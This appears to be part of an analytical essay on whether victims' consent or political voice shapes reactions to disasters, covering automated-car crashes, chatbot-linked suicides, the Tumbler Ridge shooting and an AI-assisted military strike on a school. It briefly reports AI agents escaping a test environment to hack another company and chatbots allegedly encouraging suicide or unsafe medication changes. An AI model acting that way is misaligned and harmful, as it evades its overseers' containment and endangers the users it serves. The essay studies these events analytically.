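All these victims were bystanders, so consent can't explain why some received an apology within days and others waited years for the truth. The victims' ability to press their claims explains the difference fairly well. The best evidence is the Bravo nuclear test, which harmed both Japanese fishermen and Marshall Islanders. The fishermen, who had an independent government, received their first payment nine years before the islanders did. The victims at Sverdlovsk couldn't press a claim because they didn't know what had caused the outbreak.

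Voice is a much weaker guide to what happened to the programs. How much a government wanted to keep an activity explains these outcomes better than either consent or voice. All four programs continued after the accident, whoever spoke for the dead. The two restrictions, on atmospheric tests and on guests at the controls, did follow the accidents with Japanese victims, as the idea predicts. But the superpowers could still test bombs underground, and the Navy did not need civilian guests at the controls. Even Japan's protests failed when they opposed something the government badly wanted to keep, as in the Pacific from 1954 to 1958.

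Four cases chosen because they differ in how strong a voice the victims had can illustrate the idea but can't establish it. In both cases with a strong spokesman, Japan spoke for the victims of an American program, so the results may reflect the value of that one alliance. The two cases of controlled information come from communist states, which might have ignored the victims even if the facts had been public. The Marshall Islanders are a useful exception, because a democracy ignored them although the cause was public. The sample also leaves out any accident that a government hid completely, and such cases would tend to support the idea.

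Comparing voice with consent properly would also require accidents that killed volunteers. The loss of the Thresher may indicate what these would show, since the Navy kept most of the evidence about its dead volunteers secret and the submarine force continued. A researcher could take many accidents and record, without looking at the outcome, whether the victims had volunteered, whether the press could report the cause within a month, and whether the families could sue or vote. If voice matters more, the deaths of volunteers whose families can campaign should damage programs more than the deaths of bystanders whom nobody represents. Until then, the four cases support a narrower conclusion, that voice affects how soon victims get answers and money but rarely stops a program that a government considers essential.

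## Driver and pedestrian deaths involving automated cars

No government depends on any one maker of automated cars as heavily as the US Navy depended on submarines. Competing private companies build these cars, so a regulator can stop one company without giving up the technology. The cars have killed both people who chose to use them and people who were only crossing the road or standing beside it.

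A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver remains responsible. A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Companies usually test robotaxis first with a paid backup driver, who is supposed to take over if something goes wrong. Two accidents, one involving each kind of system, had very different consequences.

| | Joshua Brown, 2016 | Elaine Herzberg, 2018 | Cruise pedestrian, 2023 |
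|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the car | Owner and driver | Bystander | Bystander |
| Result | Died | Died | Survived with serious injuries |
| Who was legally driving | Brown | Uber's backup driver | Nobody in the car |
| Time to suspension | Never suspended | 1 day (by Uber), 8 days (by Arizona) | 22 days |
| Later course | Autopilot stayed on sale | Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 | General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024 |

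Only the accidents that harmed bystanders led to a suspension, but the details make this much less convincing evidence for the consent explanation than it first appears.

### Joshua Brown and Autopilot

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old former Navy SEAL, was using Tesla's Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across his path. His car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed him.

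Brown had probably accepted the risk about as fully as an ordinary motorist can. According to Popular Science's *Tesla's fatal crash can't be blamed on software errors*, he had recorded several YouTube videos praising the car and Autopilot. He could have taken over at any moment, but he kept his hands off the wheel for long periods despite repeated automated warnings, Fortune (2017) reported. But he may not have known how the system could fail. The car's automatic brakes were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and drivers could not rely on them to stop for a vehicle crossing the road.

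The NTSB found in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* that the truck driver failed to yield and that Brown was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for so long.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, closed its own investigation in January 2017 without a recall, according to IndustryWeek's *Tesla Avoids Recall in Probe of Death Linked to Autopilot* (2017). NHTSA had not identified a trend of defects, but it said it was not ruling out a defect. The Autopilot program survived the accident, though by then Tesla had changed the system so that drivers who ignored its warnings could lose the use of it for the rest of the trip.

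A later NHTSA investigation suggests that Tesla owners' consent was less informed than it had seemed. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot because the controls against misuse were too weak. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update, so owners kept the system.

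### Elaine Herzberg and the Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. But Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB's accident report, the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

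The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The software would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic brakes. Uber relied on the backup driver, who had been looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds.

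NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply to test automated cars, and that it have experts review their safety plans before testing begins. That would have given Tempe's residents a little of the collective consent that British regulators want for dams and nuclear plants.

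Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended them a week later. The company resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, after changing the software to keep an object's movement history and to brake as hard as allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. In 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to a competitor.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi

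On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too. It then rolled 20 feet to the curb with her pinned underneath, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023) reports that the DMV acted on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first failed to provide the complete video of the accident, but Cruise insisted it had done so promptly.

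Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver (GM Authority, 2023), but it chose to halt its robotaxis nationwide. It paid the victim roughly $10 million in a settlement and paid a state fine for not being fully truthful. GM closed Cruise 14 months after the accident.

### What else differed between the three companies

Tesla was selling a finished product, so NHTSA had to find a defect before it could seek a recall. Cruise needed a permit, which the DMV can suspend immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Uber was only running tests, which it could stop without taking anything away from customers. These differences alone could explain the pattern in the table.

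Who was driving also matters. Brown was legally the driver of his own car, which made it easier to treat his death as a driver's mistake. In Tempe, the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got probation, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Perrow described this tendency to blame operators. Blaming the driver didn't keep Uber's program going, perhaps because the official finding came 20 months after the tests had stopped. Cruise's car had no driver, so the only driver to blame was the one who had hit the pedestrian first.

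Cruise's conduct makes its case particularly hard to use as evidence about consent. The DMV also considered the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended Cruise even if the company had shown it the whole video on the first day. But 22 days is a long time to leave a supposedly dangerous fleet on the road, which suggests that what the agency learned later affected its decision.

Money probably had more to do with how Uber's and Cruise's programs finally ended. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year when it sold its unit. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and said it was withdrawing because of the cost of expanding and growing competition. Tesla, by contrast, could earn money from Autopilot while improving it.

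### The same cars with different victims

Tesla allows a better comparison because both drivers and bystanders have died in crashes involving its driver-assistance systems. If Autopilot survived Brown's death because he had consented to the risk, a bystander's death should have been a greater threat to the program.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and crashed into a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

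Their case went to a federal jury in Miami in August 2025. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible. They awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

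People inside the cars had done worse in court. Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, one brought by an injured driver and the other by two injured passengers and the estate of the driver who died. But it settled with the family of another dead driver, Walter Huang, in 2024, just before the trial. An owner who ignored a warning has a weaker claim than Benavides, who received none. This is the *volenti* maxim, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the California juries did not accept that Autopilot had caused the crashes. These few trials also had different facts, so they can't show how much the victims' consent mattered.

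A judge upheld the Miami verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that a punitive award makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida's attorney general also sided with Tesla, even though the crash happened in Florida. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the state wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

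The verdict made a bystander's death expensive, but Autopilot stayed on the road. In June 2026 a Tesla whose driver was using Autopilot crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (Popa, 2026, *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home*). Like the residents of Remscheid, she had not accepted the risk. NHTSA began a special crash investigation. That October a Tesla killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California, reportedly while using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance system (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*).

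The regulator therefore responded in much the same way whether the victim was an owner or a stranger. It investigated and, at most, obtained a recall. This counts against premise 3, at least for a product that many people already own.

### How safe people want automated cars to be

The public seems to have reacted more strongly to Herzberg's death than the treatment of Tesla would suggest. The Drive's *How Much New-Tech Transportation Death Will We Tolerate?* reports that the motoring organization AAA found the share of Americans afraid to ride in an automated car rose from 63 to 73 percent over a few months that included the Tempe crash. AAA asked about riding in such a car, so people may have been thinking more of their own safety than of a stranger's rights.

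Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven cars. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than today's traffic risk, a factor still well below Starr's ratio of 1,000 to 1.

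Something other than consent may explain why people demand such high safety standards of automated cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, and traced these standards to distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks he is an excellent driver won't be impressed by a car that is only slightly safer than average.

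These surveys asked for one overall level of safety. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports six earlier surveys by the same three researchers, with 1,928 participants in total, that compared the lives of passengers with those of pedestrians. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the car could save only one pedestrian, approval for sacrificing the passenger fell to 23 percent.

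If people thought a passenger had accepted the risk and a pedestrian had not, more of them should have favored the pedestrian when the numbers were equal. The scenario is an imperfect test, because the car had to swerve to kill its passenger, and people often judge an action more harshly than a failure to act. Still, the number of people saved clearly mattered a great deal to respondents, and there is little sign that the passenger's choice to get in mattered to them.

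Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, would already pass the lower of the two standards that Liu and colleagues found. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives the company's figures for more than 270 million miles. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, making them between five and six times as safe. They were involved in 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, making them about 14 times as safe by that measure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so its older miles may not show how safe its present cars are. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

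### Robotaxi accidents through late 2026

The first fatal crash involving a car with no driver happened in San Francisco in January 2025, NBC Bay Area reported. A speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into a Waymo that had slowed to 5 miles an hour, according to EVWire. He later died in the hospital. Human drivers started both accidents, and Waymo's service continued after both.

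Waymo has had more trouble over accidents in which no person died. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that people in the Bay Area called for tighter regulation after a Waymo killed Kitkat, a popular neighborhood cat, in October 2025. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had only minor injuries, but NHTSA opened an investigation.

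The harshest response followed incidents that hurt nobody. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. Another Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market, as it had in May after similar incidents.

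California restricted Waymo six days after the construction-zone incident on the freeway, but took 22 days to suspend Cruise after a serious injury. Consent was not at issue in the Waymo incident, because there were no victims. Slovic's idea of signal value, meaning what an accident indicates about future risk, explains the restriction better. Waymo had already tried to fix the problem once, so each new incident was a sign that the next one might kill a road worker.

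### Stopping a firm and stopping a technology

After the Tempe crash, other companies slowed their robotaxi plans, according to AZPM, the public broadcaster in southern Arizona. Few of them had much of a safety record, so one company's failure could easily look like a failure of the whole technology.

Five years later, the California DMV suspended only Cruise, and Waymo went on carrying passengers in San Francisco. City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension and repeated his call for the state's other robotaxi regulator to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Waymo kept growing, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week and operating driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways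 After A Series Of Incidents*.

The freeway ban applied to Waymo but not to its rivals. Tesla had begun a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA began examining that day how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The service continued, and the cars had eight crashes in about two months, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026).

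Under the categories of absorbed, restricted and ended, Cruise's robotaxi program ended, while the robotaxi industry as a whole absorbed the accident. The United States had no alternative to the shuttle, so grounding it in 2003 left the country without a way to launch its own astronauts. When companies compete, a regulator can stop one more easily because passengers can use another, and stopping one sets the technology back less. This holds only while people believe the fault is confined to one company. If several companies relied on the same faulty software, suspending one would leave the danger on the road, and the regulator would have to decide whether to stop them all.

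## An AI disaster with civilian victims

Premise 4 is that the victims of an AI disaster would be bystanders. The cars that hit Elaine Herzberg and others used one kind of AI, but most warnings of a disaster concern systems that write code, advise on biology, choose military targets or talk to teenagers. Whether the dead had accepted any risk would depend on which of these systems was involved, and so would the chance of proving its involvement.

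### Almost no crew

When a spacecraft breaks up, it kills the crew flying it. Almost nobody is in that position with AI. The engineers who build a model work in offices, and if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the engineers are in no more danger than anyone else who might need that hospital. The closest equivalents are backup drivers in test cars and soldiers whose own weapons depend on AI.

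A deadly AI failure will therefore usually kill users or outsiders, which supports premise 4. Without a crew, developers also lose a source of early warning. Test pilots died finding faults in aircraft before passengers flew in them, but testing a chatbot doesn't put the tester's life at risk, so a lethal fault can go unnoticed until the product reaches the public.

Developers as a group would be among the victims only in the worst case. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Barber's *The AI Race Has No Brake* (2026). A researcher who believes this and stays in the job has accepted the risk only for himself.

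### Four disasters and their victims

| Disaster | Likely victims | Had they accepted the risk? | Could investigators trace it to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals or power | Patients and residents (bystanders) | No | Sometimes, if the attacker used a company's servers |
| Engineered pathogen | Anyone (bystanders) | No | Probably only with the culprit's own records |
| Military targeting error | Civilians, usually foreign (bystanders) | No | Perhaps, but the military holds the evidence |
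| Harm to chatbot users | Users, some of them children (second-party victims) | Adults partly, children hardly at all | Often, from saved conversations |

A hospital patient has accepted the risks of treatment, but not the risk that somebody else's AI will shut down the ward's computers. AI systems can already break into other organizations. According to Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that should have stayed inside a test environment hacked into another company in July 2026. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* calls this OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, after the AI company they hacked. In that case, there was a developer to hold responsible. But if a criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computers, no developer has a record of what he asked it to do. Even if the police caught him, a hospital might struggle to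 show which deaths he had caused, because the patients were already ill.

A pathogen would be harder still to trace. Investigators would have to establish that the outbreak was artificial, find out who made the pathogen, and show that a model gave them help they couldn't have found elsewhere. It took 13 years to prove where the anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from, even though it was a single leak upwind of its victims. Developers acknowledge the danger. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, OpenAI has said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

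The other two kinds of harm have already happened, although the part that AI played is often in dispute.

### Deaths of chatbot users

People choose to use chatbots and can easily refuse. But they don't know the odds of serious harm, and accepting the risk of a wrong answer doesn't mean accepting the risk that a chatbot will encourage suicide. A child's agreement counts even less as consent.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. "They're experimenting on our kids," she said of the company, in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. After the lawsuit, Character.AI barred children from using its chatbots, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits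 against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). Character.AI and Google, which had invested in the company, later settled with several families. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that Character.AI and the plaintiffs' lawyers issued a joint statement praising the company's steps on teenage safety.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that he had misused the product. This reply resembles the *volenti* defense because it puts responsibility on the user. The company still introduced parental controls about a month after the suit. That October, California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who mention suicide and lets injured people sue.

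More cases followed in 2026. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another family wants a court to pause ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service. The Star reports that their lawyer, Meetali Jain, told them a lawsuit could make OpenAI change course, though publicity had not.

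The outcome so far is "restricted", rather than "absorbed" or "ended". The strictest changes protect children, the users least able to consent, which gives some support to premise 2. But people protect children from many dangers without thinking about consent, and a company can exclude its youngest users and keep most of its business.

### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for gun violence eight months earlier. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the company closed the account but did not tell the police, and that she opened another. According to Michael Geist's blog (2026), OpenAI had concluded that her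 activity did not meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk".

The students had no part in the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. One complaint alleges that OpenAI had decided their safety was "an acceptable risk" (*Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI by families of Canada mass-shooting victims*). Thirty more complaints filed in September allege that the company's public relations officials overruled its safety team. OpenAI denies this.

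OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Newsday. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* reports that OpenAI also agreed to set up a direct line to the Canadian police. Ministers threatened to regulate, then hesitated. At the end of April the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said, "Hard cases make bad laws" (Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026)). Six weeks later the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, including through crisis measures (paNOW's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026)). The bill would also create a commission to enforce the rules (Government of Canada (2026)).

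The deaths evidently widened a law that Canada was already considering. According to The Logic, earlier versions dealt mainly with social media, and ministers began talking publicly about chatbots after they learned of the shooter's messages. The argument against stricter rules is that companies would have to scan and interpret millions of private conversations to decide what to report to police, often knowing little about the user's circumstances.

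These deaths allow a comparison like the one between Tesla's drivers and bystanders, because the same product harmed both users and outsiders. Both kinds of death led to restrictions, and neither has taken ChatGPT off the market. One user's family wants a service paused. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the Tumbler Ridge shooter gravely wounded, has asked for narrower measures, including a lasting ban on users whose accounts OpenAI closes for violent misuse. There are only a handful of cases, but bystanders' deaths don't yet seem to threaten chatbots more than users' deaths do.

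### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile struck a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. A Bloomberg investigation, summarized in Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, found that at least 123 of the dead were children.

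*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on an AI program called the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Air Force Times reports that Maven used a built-in Anthropic model, Claude, to rank the targets, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. These reports show that AI was important to the campaign, but not that it chose the school.

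Accounts of the strike have changed. In March, sources told reporters that humans were to blame (Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst's note about the site was missed and that computer systems did not share information. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts had contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, because software can recommend a target from outdated data and an officer can approve it without checking.

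Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets, according to Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon has the evidence but has not released it. AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished in late October.

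Semafor expects people to view civilian deaths from automation differently from deaths that humans cause, even if autonomous weapons prove safer overall. The early rush to blame AI fits that prediction. But no limit on Maven has become public, and The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the inquiry exposed. The military use of AI has so far continued despite the deaths of more than a hundred children who had accepted no risk. They were foreigners in an enemy country, like the civilians in the Amiriyah bunker, so their deaths are weak evidence of what would happen after a similar error at home.

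### Airships and reactors as precedents

In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, warned that commercial pressure was pushing companies to release AI tools before they understood the flaws. He thought a disaster like the loss of the airship Hindenburg was "very plausible" (The Guardian, *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster*, 2026). He said the Hindenburg made airships "a dead technology" (Tangermann, *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*). His examples of a possible AI disaster included a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a hack carried out with AI (AInauten, *Race for AI is making Hindenburg-style disaster ‘a real risk’*).

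The Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937. Of the 36 people who died, 22 were crew, 13 were passengers and one was a member of the landing party. The accident supports Wooldridge's warning that a technology can lose public confidence suddenly, but because none of the dead were bystanders, it counts against the idea that consent protects a technology. The airship also had a rival in the airplane, which would soon carry passengers across the Atlantic, whereas nothing similar is about to replace AI.

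Nuclear power is the other common comparison. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported building more of it, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds were opposed. Just Security cites statistical work that associates the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl than before. These are associations, and the cost of reactors also discouraged builders. Most countries kept running their existing reactors, so "restricted" describes the outcome better than "ended".

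Local opposition can slow AI as well as nuclear power, because AI needs data centers, which have neighbors who can object, as reactors do. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov found at least 71 percent of Americans opposed to a data center in their area, more than oppose a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. This opposition formed without any deaths, among people worried about their electricity bills. After a disaster, opponents of AI would already be organized and have specific projects to oppose.

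### Acting before anyone dies

Some people who want AI development slowed reject all these comparisons. After an airship fire or a reactor accident, they argue, politicians could wait to act because their own lives were not at stake. But a single AI disaster could kill everyone, possibly with no smaller one as a warning. They think politicians who understood this would treat AI like the threat of war with a rival power and act before anyone had died.

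If that is right, premise 4 applies differently here, because the bystanders would include presidents and senators, while bystanders in the past have often lacked the political voice to stop a program. Nuclear weapons, the argument's main example, are less encouraging. Governments understood the power of these weapons very early, and the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want disarmament, but they went on to explode hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere. Both knew the weapons could kill them, but neither would give them up while the other might keep them. A further objection is that most people change their minds after a visceral event, and rarely because of an abstract forecast.

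Coxon's resignation was an unplanned test. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Axios reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first."

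So politicians can be alarmed without any deaths. The argument about extinction may not have persuaded them, since more senior people had made it for years with less effect. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centers had prepared the audience, and that the post may have spread partly because it was already spreading. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* dismisses the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. Even alarmed politicians may be far from adopting a restriction that makes their government give up something it wants.

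### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) applies Starr's question, "How safe is safe enough?", to AI. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, the same as the later British limit for people living near a plant.

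Governments have not agreed on a figure for acceptable risk from AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organizations have set their own standards instead, which in effect lets technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable. They object to goals such as preventing a "large-scale catastrophe" because the companies define neither the catastrophe nor the probability they would tolerate. By contrast, engineers grade ordinary safety equipment numerically, and the strictest grade allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed.

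Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year for every person alive. That is roughly 100 times the British limit for the public, and no regulator would let a factory expose its neighbors to a risk close to it. The estimate is one researcher's judgment, and according to Barber, Hubinger considers the danger from today's models low.

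The same example shows why a threshold would be hard to enforce. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but they can't measure the rate of a disaster that has never happened. Thresholds work better for narrower uses. For example, a military could test how often a targeting system mistakes a school for a base, and refuse to use the system if the error rate is above a set limit.

Critics also complain that nobody asked the people at risk for their consent. Jain's organization, Tech Justice Law (2026), accuses OpenAI of "treating the general public like guinea pigs". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI executives to people playing Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

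Developers mostly reply that they are working to make the risk smaller. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "completely untrue" that the people making its hardest decisions do not prioritize safety. According to Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), Amodei has called for companies to slow down, accept outside evaluators and agree on common safety standards. These responses address the charge of carelessness but don't give anyone a way to refuse the risk.

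A strict consent rule would forbid AI for the same reason it would forbid driving. Hansson's test, whether the people who bear a risk get a fair share of the benefits, is more useful here. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, came close to applying it when he sued OpenAI in October 2026. He granted that AI would help cure cancer, but said none of that happens in a chat with a teenager. An office worker who uses AI every day gets some benefit in return for the risk, while the children in Minab got none.

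### What could blunt the reaction

Deaths attributed to chatbots happen one at a time, in different towns, and each has other possible causes. More than 30 lawsuits against AI companies had accumulated before September, but they never shocked the public all at once, as Ramstein did. Disputes over the cause can also delay a reaction until people have lost interest. Eight months after the Minab strike, the public still had no official account of what the software did.

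Daily use could make AI programs more or less likely to survive such an accident. People who use AI for routine tasks may see an accident as a flaw in a familiar tool, as they do with train wrecks. But Axios finds that most people consider AI only modestly useful, and they might give it up without much regret. Employers and governments that have built AI into their work would find it harder to give up.

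Rivalry between states is probably AI's strongest protection against being stopped after an accident. Just Security warns that a slowdown after an accident could let China overtake the United States. That is a reason to prevent accidents, but after one it would become a reason to continue. Khlaaf and Myers West think talk of an arms race already serves to excuse lower safety standards. A government that considers AI essential to its defense has the same reason to continue that the US Navy had after losing the Thresher.

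Some models also can't be recalled. Tesla could change the software in every car it had sold, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have a copy. A ban would stop law-abiding users first. This might persuade a government that a ban is pointless, or lead to much harsher limits on publishing the next model.

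### The likelier outcomes

Harm to chatbot users will most likely lead to more restrictions like the existing ones, such as age limits, crisis procedures and damages. This is the safest of the four forecasts because it only extends a pattern. A larger number of deaths from one identifiable fault could force a company to withdraw a particular model.

A military AI program will probably survive a targeting error that kills civilians abroad, because the state wants the system, controls the evidence and can blame the officer who approved the strike. The program would be at greater risk if the error killed the country's own citizens, or soldiers whose families could campaign. This forecast rests on only one large case, and the Pentagon's findings could still change that case's outcome.

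The response to a cyberattack would depend largely on whether investigators could trace it to one company's model. If they traced deaths in a hospital to such a model, regulators could suspend it and let its competitors continue, as California did with Cruise. If the attacker had used a copy that couldn't be traced, the public might well treat the attack as an ordinary crime. A restriction on AI seems somewhat more likely than not if the model is traced, and unlikely if it isn't.

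Of the four cases, an engineered pathogen is the most likely to end some AI activity, perhaps the publication of powerful models or their use in some kinds of biology. It could kill people in every country, including government leaders, and few people would feel safe afterwards. The response is also the hardest to predict, because investigators might take years to prove that a model played a role, or never prove it, and governments would meanwhile want the best available AI to help find a vaccine.
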